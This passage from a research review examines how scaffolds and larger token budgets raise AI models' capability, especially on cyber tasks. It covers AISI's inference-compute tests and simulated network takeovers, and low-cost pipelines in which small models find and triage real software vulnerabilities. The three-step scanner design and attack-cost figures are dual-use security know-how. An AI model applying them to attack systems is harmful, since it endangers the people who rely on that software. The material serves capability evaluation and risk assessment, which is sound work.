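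Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on ten open-weight models and got a different result for Qwen. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, another issue-repair benchmark, OpenCode led by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.7 with the strongest. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues turned off reasoning, which makes responses shorter and less likely to hit a length limit.

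The pattern was less smooth for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complex scaffold, but that a very good model may not need one. The smallest of these differences could disappear if the experiment were rerun.

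More open-ended tasks gave the opposite result. On ProgramBench, which asks an agent to build a whole program from scratch, only the newest and strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, where agents have to work out how to use an existing code repository, OpenCode similarly began to help only partway up each model family. This is close to what the arithmetic of long tasks predicts.

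### Price and performance

A scaffold can also make a given level of performance cheaper, which affects who can afford it. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. For most benchmarks, the leaderboard has one general scaffold and one built for that benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this saving to two years of ordinary price declines.

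The benefit varied between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, the specialised scaffold made the models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, it improved some models and made others worse. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both changed scaffold, compared with 50% if the order were random. A ranking of models on GAIA can therefore depend heavily on the scaffold.

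Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after adjusting for the benchmark and the price of the run. But stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for price removes part of the difference between models. The results are also relative to one general scaffold, and the specialised scaffolds would have looked less impressive against a better one.

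They suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would strengthen the largest AI companies, but say their data can't show this. If they are right, better scaffolds would make frontier systems more capable without helping people who use cheaper models catch up.

### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

People wrote the scaffolds in most of these experiments, but in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote them for weaker ones. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people know, believe and want. For example, a question may depend on whether a character saw someone move an object.

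The strong model (the builder) received 195 sample questions with answers, plus code for calling the weaker model (the target). It could write any scaffold, but the target's weights stayed the same throughout. The builder tested a draft on the samples, studied the mistakes and revised the draft, using about five rounds of testing on average. The researchers then ran the finished scaffold on a hidden set of 3,900 questions.

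GPT-5.4-mini, the main target, averaged 49% without a scaffold. Across 57 scaffolds by different builders, its average rose to 76%, and the best run reached 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62% without a scaffold. A scaffold that people designed for this kind of question scored 94%, slightly better than the best automatic one.

The weaker target, GPT-5.4-mini, improved by an average of 26 points with scaffolds from the same five builders, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started at 76%, improved by 11. Gemini's scores fell in nine of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where it had already been doing well, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell in none. But much of the difference in gains comes from the different starting points, since the scaffolds eliminated similar shares of each model's errors, about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini.

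Much of the gain came from ordinary code that answered questions without calling the target model. Scaffolds tended to score higher when code answered more of the questions. In three of the runs with GPT-5.4-mini, code answered 98% to 100% of the questions, and accuracy was between 88% and 91%. The builder had worked out rules that fit the benchmark and written a program to apply them. Calling these systems "scaffolded GPT-5.4-mini" is misleading because they hardly used the model.

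Scaffolds improved results even without a stronger builder. GPT-5.4-mini gained 17 to 22 points when it wrote its own scaffold, depending on the coding product it worked in. Other builders produced average gains of 27 to 31 points in the same products. Raising Opus 4.7's reasoning effort from low to extra high also raised the average score of its scaffolds from 71% to 86%.

Errors remained where the builders could not turn the problem into rules. One benchmark tests reasoning about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Clara believes. The strongest scaffolds got almost every question right without nesting but only 70% at the deepest level, and deception made these questions harder. They also made mistakes when inferring a person's goal from ambiguous actions, with accuracy as low as 68% on one question type.

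This method matters for access because the builder has to write the code only once. Anyone with a cheap model can then run the finished code without paying for the stronger model again. But the builders had solved examples to learn from and an exact way to score each draft, and someone attempting a dangerous task would often lack both. Qian and colleagues did not test dangerous tasks.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) compares help from code with help from a model's own judgement. On the USPTO benchmark, an automatically optimised code scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 33% to 58% and the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by more, from 16% to 48%. In another version, each model used guidance developed beforehand to review its own steps and could replace them. Here DeepSeek gained more than Qwen, rising to 57% while Qwen reached 36%.

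Without the guidance, self-review lowered Qwen's score from 16% to 12%. Qwen changed its own work too readily, and the changes did more harm than good. The critic in the earlier worked example had the same problem. Weaker models therefore seem to gain most from scaffolds that do the difficult part for them, and least from scaffolds that rely on the models' own planning or criticism.

### Why the effects range from near zero to 28 points

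Much of the difference between these results comes from the baseline. The scaffolds compared by METR and by Liu and Han all gave the model a working loop and a way to run commands, which may be nearly enough for a strong coding model. When Liu and Han removed either Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its normal results on the 45 hard tasks. The comparison behind Starace's 28-point gap also changed the web tools, and Qian and colleagues measured their best gain, 42 points, against a model with no scaffold. All of these experiments report a "scaffold effect", but they measure different things.

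Scaffold effects are easiest to see when a model can do some of the tasks but not most of them. In Starace's study, Gemini and GPT-5.5 using ReAct correctly answered every Level 2 question that came with a document, so no other scaffold could do better. Haiku did so badly on documents that little can be learned about planning from its results there. A weak model and a strong one are rarely both in this middle range on the same test.

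A small overall effect can also be the sum of larger effects that cancel out. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench with two strong models. Better file tools raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points, and helper agents with jobs specific to the benchmark raised them by 5.9 and 4.5. Shortening the transcript to save space lowered the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed details that the agent needed later. General-purpose helper agents also lowered the scores. If a scaffold shows no overall effect because its good and bad components cancel out, its developers could improve it by removing the bad ones.

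Models can also come to depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. In Liu and Han's own tests, turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but slightly raised its scores in Claude Code and OpenCode. Starace turned reasoning off, which could therefore have changed which scaffold looked best and the size of the gaps between scaffolds.

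Some reported scaffold effects are technical faults. Liu and Han describe a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model. Both differences are larger than most scaffold effects in the controlled experiments. An evaluator who sees a weak model do badly in a new scaffold should check the connection before drawing conclusions about the model.

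The results depend so much on the task that a gain on one benchmark can't be assumed to carry over to another. Hu and colleagues found that a richer scaffold helped weaker models more on one kind of programming and stronger models more on another. A dangerous task may differ from both, so estimating how much a scaffold adds to a weak model's dangerous abilities requires testing that model in that scaffold on tasks similar to the dangerous ones.

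## Experiments that raise the compute budget

A scaffold's stopping rule limits how much text a model can read and write before a run ends. Evaluators can raise that limit without changing the model, prompts or tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the largest experiment of this kind, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). AISI gave frontier models much bigger token budgets than most evaluations allow. The extra tokens helped a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On the hardest tasks, they mostly helped the stronger models.

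### How the experiment worked

The main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). All six ran in the same simple ReAct-style scaffold on five benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues added results that AISI had already collected on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models, though only two had results on all seven tests.

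Budgets ranged from 5 million tokens per attempt on the academic questions to 100 million on the longest cyber exercise. A transcript that long does not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so whenever the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model. This technique is called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the scaffold ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

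In half of the main experiment's attempts, the scaffold reported to the model whether each answer was right and stopped at the first correct one. In the other half, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. Each model made five attempts at each task under each condition. The cyber tests always notified the model when it succeeded.

The team reported the results as a cumulative curve, which gives the average score reached by the time each attempt has used *t* tokens:

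*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ · **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *s*ᵢ is the best score in attempt *i*, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The term **1**(κᵢ ≤ *t*) is 1 when *t* is at least κᵢ and 0 otherwise. If two of five attempts succeed, one after 1 million tokens and the other after 4 million, the curve stays at zero until it rises to 20% at 1 million and then to 40% at 4 million.

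This curve can never fall, because a model still gets credit for a right answer that it later abandons. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The curves therefore show the results a user could get if they had some way of recognising the best answer.

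### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual budget with their own larger one. The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks are estimates, because some published evaluations limit time or turns instead of tokens. The table uses the top of the estimated range.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
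| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied so much between models that the spread was nearly as big as the average gain. The FrontierMath figure is especially rough because the team used only 12 problems, so each one changes a model's score by more than 8 points.

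The gains on software tasks are small because evaluators already allow large budgets for these tasks, and most of the improvement comes below the budget where this comparison starts. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The models had no tools on that benchmark and no way to test a draft, though the scaffold or the automated grader may also have hidden some improvement.

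### What correctness feedback adds

Models gained more from extra submissions on Humanity's Last Exam when they were told whether an answer was right. They answered about 24% of the questions correctly on their first submission in both conditions. Later submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it.

Without feedback, 98% of the attempts ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 2% ran out of tokens. A bigger budget helps little once a model has settled on a wrong answer. With feedback, the model kept searching, and it typically took 12 or 13 submissions to achieve most of the gain. Some of that gain may have come from guessing, although the team removed multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder.

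The practical difference is probably larger than 25 points against 9, because the condition without feedback gave credit for a right answer anywhere in the list, while a real user would have to work out which answer was right. This is the verifier problem from the arithmetic of repeated attempts, measured here on frontier models.

Feedback helped less on the other benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on the other three, but FrontierMath had only 12 problems, too few to detect anything but a large effect. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic when a user already has an outside check, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. An attacker testing a software exploit often has such a check.

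### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can outscore an older one by solving new tasks, by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, or by solving them more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. **Reach** is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs for the tasks within its reach. **Reliability** is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed.

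Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks that had enough tasks to analyse. The team's regression implies that the newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a cyber task of average difficulty within reach. The difference was 25 points on TerminalBench but less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability rose on every benchmark except HealthBench, by about 22 points on the cyber tasks and 15 on TerminalBench.

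Efficiency improved on four of the six tests, but showed no clear improvement on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. On cyber tasks within each model's reach, the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest. On the cyber tasks that every model could solve, it needed about 40% as many. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the test.

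These measures compare generations of models at large budgets. They show that newer models are better, mainly in reach and reliability, but not that newer models gain more than older ones from an extra million tokens. The slopes of the curves are better evidence for that.

### Cyber tasks

AISI's main cyber test is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens produced the first solutions to about 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, so an individual attacker could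 afford many attempts.

All ten models that took this cyber test were still improving at 50 million tokens, while SWE-Bench Pro scores had almost stopped rising by 30 million. An ordinary software benchmark can therefore level off at a budget where a cyber test is still rising, so it can't substitute for the cyber test. These results don't show that compute raises dangerous abilities faster than ordinary ones, because the two tests differ in difficulty and in how far a model can get early on.

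A larger budget also lengthens the estimated time horizon. AISI bases its horizon on an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50%. It estimates that the horizon for frontier models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is very uncertain. When AISI published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* earlier in 2026, its longest task took a person 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI considered their horizons impossible to calculate. The later 14-hour estimate comes from a statistical fit and probably extrapolates beyond the lengths of the tasks.

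Longer tasks need bigger budgets partly because they involve more work. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A task that takes a person an hour typically needs millions of tokens. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that the agent uses more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, much as a person would spend more hours on it, and that this is not inference scaling. On this view, a low token limit often stops a capable agent before it finishes. Raising the limit lets that agent finish, but it won't help an agent that has stopped making progress.

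### The Last Ones

The clearest example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alerts, so the attack is easier than one on a well-protected company.

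No model that AISI tested finished the exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first to finish. With a limit of 100 million tokens, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished in 3.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed the curves of five models on this exercise. Three were still rising at 100 million tokens. The other two, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off. Mythos Preview probably did so because it was already completing most of the steps. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, gained almost nothing from the last tens of millions of tokens, probably because it had reached a point it could not get past.

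Large differences between models also appear on a harder exercise, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

### Does extra compute help weaker models less?

AISI concludes that newer models gain more from additional compute. The evidence is strong for the capture-the-flag tasks, where the ranking of models by their gain from each tenfold increase in tokens almost perfectly matched their order of release. Each model's gain was measured from its first successes until its performance levelled off.

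The tendency for newer models to have steeper curves is weaker on the other benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues report correlations that imply the newer model had the steeper curve in 12 of the 15 possible pairs on each of TerminalBench and FrontierMath. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model had the steeper curve in only 8 of 15 pairs, about what chance would give.

On all five benchmarks, older models tended to gain more than newer ones when the scaffold spent the extra compute on fresh attempts. The team compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. On TerminalBench, the older model gained more in 13 of 15 pairs. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse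 with ten short attempts than with one long one.

So weaker models benefit more from starting again, while stronger models benefit more from continuing the same attempt. Starting again only helps if someone can recognise a success. Long cyberattacks favour stronger models because each new attempt must repeat the early steps before reaching the difficult ones.

These results are weaker evidence about small or cheap models, because all 12 models were at or near the frontier when they came out, between April 2025 and April 2026. Newer models also differ from older ones in many ways besides general ability, probably including how much practice they had with long tasks during training. The weakest models in AISI's wider tests of The Last Ones, GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7, had a limit of only 10 million tokens, so these tests don't show what they would have done with 100 million.

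Ruiloba Portilla compares two models that differ in size but not age. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. The larger model scored higher at every level of token use. On SciCode, a hard scientific programming benchmark, it also gained about five times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more per token. These results support the idea that extra compute helps stronger models more on hard tasks, but each curve has only three points, for low, medium and high reasoning effort.

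McFadyen and colleagues also used only one scaffold, which left planning and checking to the model. A scaffold that supplied more structure might have helped the older models more, so they describe their results as a lower bound. Other agent systems have also shown diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four other sets of results, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but at large budgets, extra tokens improved their results no faster than independent attempts would have.

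In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI also gave two cheaper open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan, and it made no special effort to tune the scaffold for them.

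A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would therefore cover about 70 DeepSeek runs, but the extra runs would help only if some got past the step where the others stopped.

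## Tests of dangerous abilities in weaker models

The best evidence on how much scaffolds add to weaker models' dangerous abilities comes from software security. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to take control of a computer. Most of the organisations that tested models on vulnerabilities sell AI models or security products, so they had reasons to prefer certain results. Some had opposing interests and tested the same vulnerabilities, which makes their results easier to judge.

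### How people find and exploit a flaw

To attack a program through an unknown flaw, an attacker has to choose where to look, find the flaw, rule out false alarms and build a working attack (an exploit). A defender does most of the same work but ends by fixing the flaw. Better tools for finding flaws therefore help both sides, while better tools for building exploits help attackers more, although defenders also use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

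Results are easier to check at some stages than at others. Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a report that a function contains a flaw may be wrong, and checking it takes more work.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Two of the flaws Anthropic showcased, both in open-source operating systems, became the usual test for cheaper models. One, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, is a simple failure to check the size of incoming data. The other, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, is subtler and depends on arithmetic that goes wrong at extreme values.

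### Spotting a flaw in the right function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Each model answered a single prompt without tools, and all eight found the flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort argues that the system around the model matters more than the model, and founded AISLE, a company that sells its own system for finding flaws.

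The models ran without a scaffold, and Fort did by hand the work that a scaffold would have to do first. Fort picked the function out of millions of lines of code, and the prompt explained that it handled data from the network. The result shows that a cheap model can spot a simple flaw once someone or something else has found the code that contains it.

The same help was often not enough for the OpenBSD flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b identified the whole problem, though Kimi K2, another open-weight model, identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had analysed the FreeBSD flaw well, labelled the OpenBSD code safe.

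### Rejecting false alarms

After Fort published these results, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b also reported a vulnerability in the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. Fort then gave six models both versions, three times each. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but correctly reported no flaw in the repaired code in only 6 of 18. One model, gpt-oss-120b, was right every time. Three others, gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, reported a flaw in the repaired code every time.

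A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have matched those three models exactly, so their perfect detection score is weak evidence that they understood the code.

False alarms matter more when a model scans a lot of code. Suppose one function in 100 has a flaw, and a model catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions. For every 100 functions, it would raise about 67 alarms, only one of them real. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function still looks much like the flawed one, and Fort acknowledged that the prompt probably nudged the models towards finding a flaw.

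Bigger models are not always better at this. Fort also gave more than 25 models a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but isn't, because it discards the user's input before using it. DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every GPT-4.1 model got it wrong. gpt-oss-120b also got it wrong, although it was the most reliable model on the repaired FreeBSD function. Each test used only one piece of code, so neither result supports a general ranking.

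### A scanner that reads every file

AISLE next built a scaffold that did not need anyone to pick out the function. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a program of about 1,700 lines that puts every file through the same three steps. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters. A second call then looks for flaws, using the briefing and worked examples of common mistakes. Finally, the model reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code, and a last call accepts or rejects the finding.

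The scanner checks all of the code, which is affordable only because the model is so cheap. The model doesn't choose which parts to check, and it never runs any code. However, each scan focuses on one file, and Fort expects the scanner to miss more complex flaws in a program's logic.

To check the scanner on a known case, Fort gave it the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the repair. Three of the six models had also taken the earlier test without a scaffold:

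| Model | Bare model, given the function: found flaw | Bare model: passed repaired code | Scanner, given the file: found flaw | Scanner: passed repaired code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The scanner seems to have eliminated gpt-oss-20b's false alarms but made it miss one flaw. With the scanner, Qwen3 32B missed more flaws than before and raised as many false alarms. The comparison is rough, because a whole file is harder to search than one function and three runs are very few. It also favors the scanner, because a run on the repaired file counted as correct if it reported nothing related to this flaw, even if it raised other false alarms in the same file.

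The approach worked less well on harder flaws. Nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's main system had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. To compare models, Fort used the flaw that nano-analyzer detected most reliably. GPT-5.4 found it in all three runs, while the cheaper mini and nano versions each found it once.

Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code. The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. The team sorted them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40, with help from AI coding assistants. Several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and FreeBSD's security team began investigating another, a memory error about 26 years old.

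So a cheap model with scaffolding can find new flaws in software that experts have studied for decades. The model calls for the whole project cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent on the review. The team examined only the top of the list of hundreds of findings, so nobody knows what share was real. The scaffold rejected only some of the false alarms, and people and other AI tools still had to help reject others.

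An outsider's rerun of the scanner shows how much of that work is left. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw, using two open-weight models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, 30 findings survived review. clearbluejar, who teaches a course on such methods, read them all and found one real defect, which wasn't the FreeBSD flaw. With gpt-oss-20b, 21 findings survived. The FreeBSD flaw was again not among them, because only one of three review rounds had judged it valid.

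Repeating the runs mostly solved the problem of missed flaws. Gemma found the showcased flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and with gpt-oss-20b the finding passed 11 of 14 further reviews. But each new run can also add false alarms for someone to check.

To shorten the list, clearbluejar added a step in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and gpt-oss-20b's from 21 to 4. The showcased flaw passed the new step in all five tries with Gemma, although clearbluejar had to test it separately because it was not among the original 30. A better scaffold thus removed most of the false alarms without a better model. The test included only one known flaw, so it can't measure how many real flaws the extra step would discard.

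### The same flaws with less help

Semgrep, a company that sells code scanners, gave models less guidance and got much worse results. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model got the file containing each showcased flaw and a plain instruction to find the vulnerability, with eight attempts per flaw. None of the 80 attempts fully identified the right flaw. The closest three, two by GPT-5.4 on FreeBSD and one by Qwen on OpenBSD, reported the right function first and explained part of the problem. Opus 4.6 reported the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight attempts, but only after reporting something else.

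The models did much better when the researchers supplied only the faulty function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the problem in all eight attempts, and Qwen did so in six. Gemini named the right function every time, but this means little because it was given only that function. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 and Qwen each gave one complete explanation and mostly partial ones in their other attempts, while Gemini missed the flaw every time.

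Semgrep concludes that the models can't find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints". Its own function-level results were better than that suggests, and its scoring was strict. A model could describe a useful lead on the FreeBSD flaw and still lose marks for leaving out a specific size limit. Semgrep also argues that AISLE's first prompts gave away how the flaw worked. It recommends having an ordinary program pick out suspicious code before the model sees it. Semgrep sells such programs, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but AISLE's bare-model results also support it, because the models AISLE tested did well when someone had narrowed the search for them.

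GPT-5.4 offers the most useful comparison between the two companies' tests. In AISLE's scanner, it found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs on the whole file. With Semgrep's plain instruction, it produced two partial explanations in eight attempts. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Semgrep ran its models in Claude Code with access to tools. If so, GPT-5.4 had a good general-purpose scaffold in Semgrep's test but still usually missed a flaw that it caught in AISLE's specialised one.

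The specialised scaffold probably did better because it contained knowledge about security. AISLE had tuned its prompts for memory errors in the C programming language, such as the FreeBSD flaw. It had also built the scanner after Anthropic published the flaw, which made this an easier test than finding an unknown one. The companies also counted success differently. Semgrep gave the most credit when the flaw was the model's main finding, while AISLE counted it wherever it appeared on the final list.

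Someone who writes a scaffold like AISLE's has to know which mistakes to look for. Once they publish it, as AISLE did, people without that knowledge can use it. Publishing such a scaffold widens access to a dangerous ability more directly than improving a general coding agent does.

### Different models in the same scaffold

Running several models in one scaffold shows how much the model still matters. Niels Provos, a security researcher, did this with an open-source framework he built, and described it on the blog of APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region. One agent directs the investigation from a written log and sends specialised agents to study the code. These agents form a theory about a flaw and test it by running code. Because everything important is in the log, each agent can start with an empty context window.

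Provos first used the framework with Anthropic's models, then switched to GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, without changing anything else. GLM 5.1 found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library and wrote a test program that confirmed it. Its runs averaged 27 million tokens, compared with roughly 10 million for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet. GLM's lower prices offset the extra tokens, so an investigation cost about the same as with Sonnet, around $30. The models worked on different software, so their token counts are only loosely comparable.

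A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the scaffold's workflow at all. Provos switched to Opus 4.7 to work out how serious GLM's discovery was, and he guided that analysis himself. In this case, a scaffolded open-weight model handled the search and most of the checking, but not the detailed study of what an attacker could do with the flaw.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger pipeline, with separate stages for finding flaws, validating them, assessing their exploitability and repairing them. "Scout" and "analyst" agents handle the first stage. In one run, the company's cybersecurity model confirmed 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

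The company also compared models in the same research scaffold. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and built working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier flagship, built working exploits for 166. Even with the same scaffold, the results of these two strong models differed nearly sixfold. A small, cheap model would probably have done worse than either.

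Part of that gap may come from specialised training, because GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work. OpenAI found a smaller gap between GPT-6 Cyber (48.5%) and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber (32.1%), on a different test of exploiting a given flaw. OpenAI sells these models, so it benefits when the newest one looks far ahead. Comparing models within one scaffold isolates the model's contribution but doesn't measure how much the scaffold added.

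The weaker result could still matter a great deal to an attacker, who may need only one working exploit.

Anthropic, which also sells the models it tests, found an even wider gap in building exploits. It had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview try to turn already-patched flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, so it was far better at finding them than at exploiting them.

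Retries might make up for some of that difference. If Opus 4.6 had a 0.5% chance of exploiting any given flaw on each attempt, 140 independent attempts would give it about an even chance of producing at least one working exploit. But both successes may have come from a single easy flaw, in which case more attempts would not help it exploit the others.

Fort's first study also looked at this stage, but less extensively. Once Fort had told the small models which defences were missing, they gave sensible answers about whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable. Fort then described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of the small models thought of the same solution. Several proposed others that looked plausible, but Fort did not build or test them. The answers are therefore much weaker evidence that the models could exploit the flaw than a working exploit would be.

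### Longer runs with cheaper models

Lower prices could make up for some of these differences. Between January and July 2026, XBOW, which sells AI security testing, tested the strongest models it could find at several price levels. Its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers models including Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM-5.2. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says that users can afford to run cheaper models for longer, and that these models sometimes overtake a frontier model as a result.

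Ziegler added that this had not worked half a year earlier, because an open-weight model would get lost on a long, complex task. The extra time the scaffold provided became useful only after better training enabled the models to use it. This explanation is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, in which some models stalled well before their token budgets ran out.

XBOW's figures for two OpenAI models show how much a better model can help. GPT-5 missed 40% of vulnerabilities, while GPT-5.5 missed 10%. Three runs of GPT-5 would cut its miss rate to about 6% if its misses were independent from run to run, but they probably aren't. GPT-5.5 did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which suggests that GPT-5 missed some vulnerabilities for lack of skill, not just by chance.

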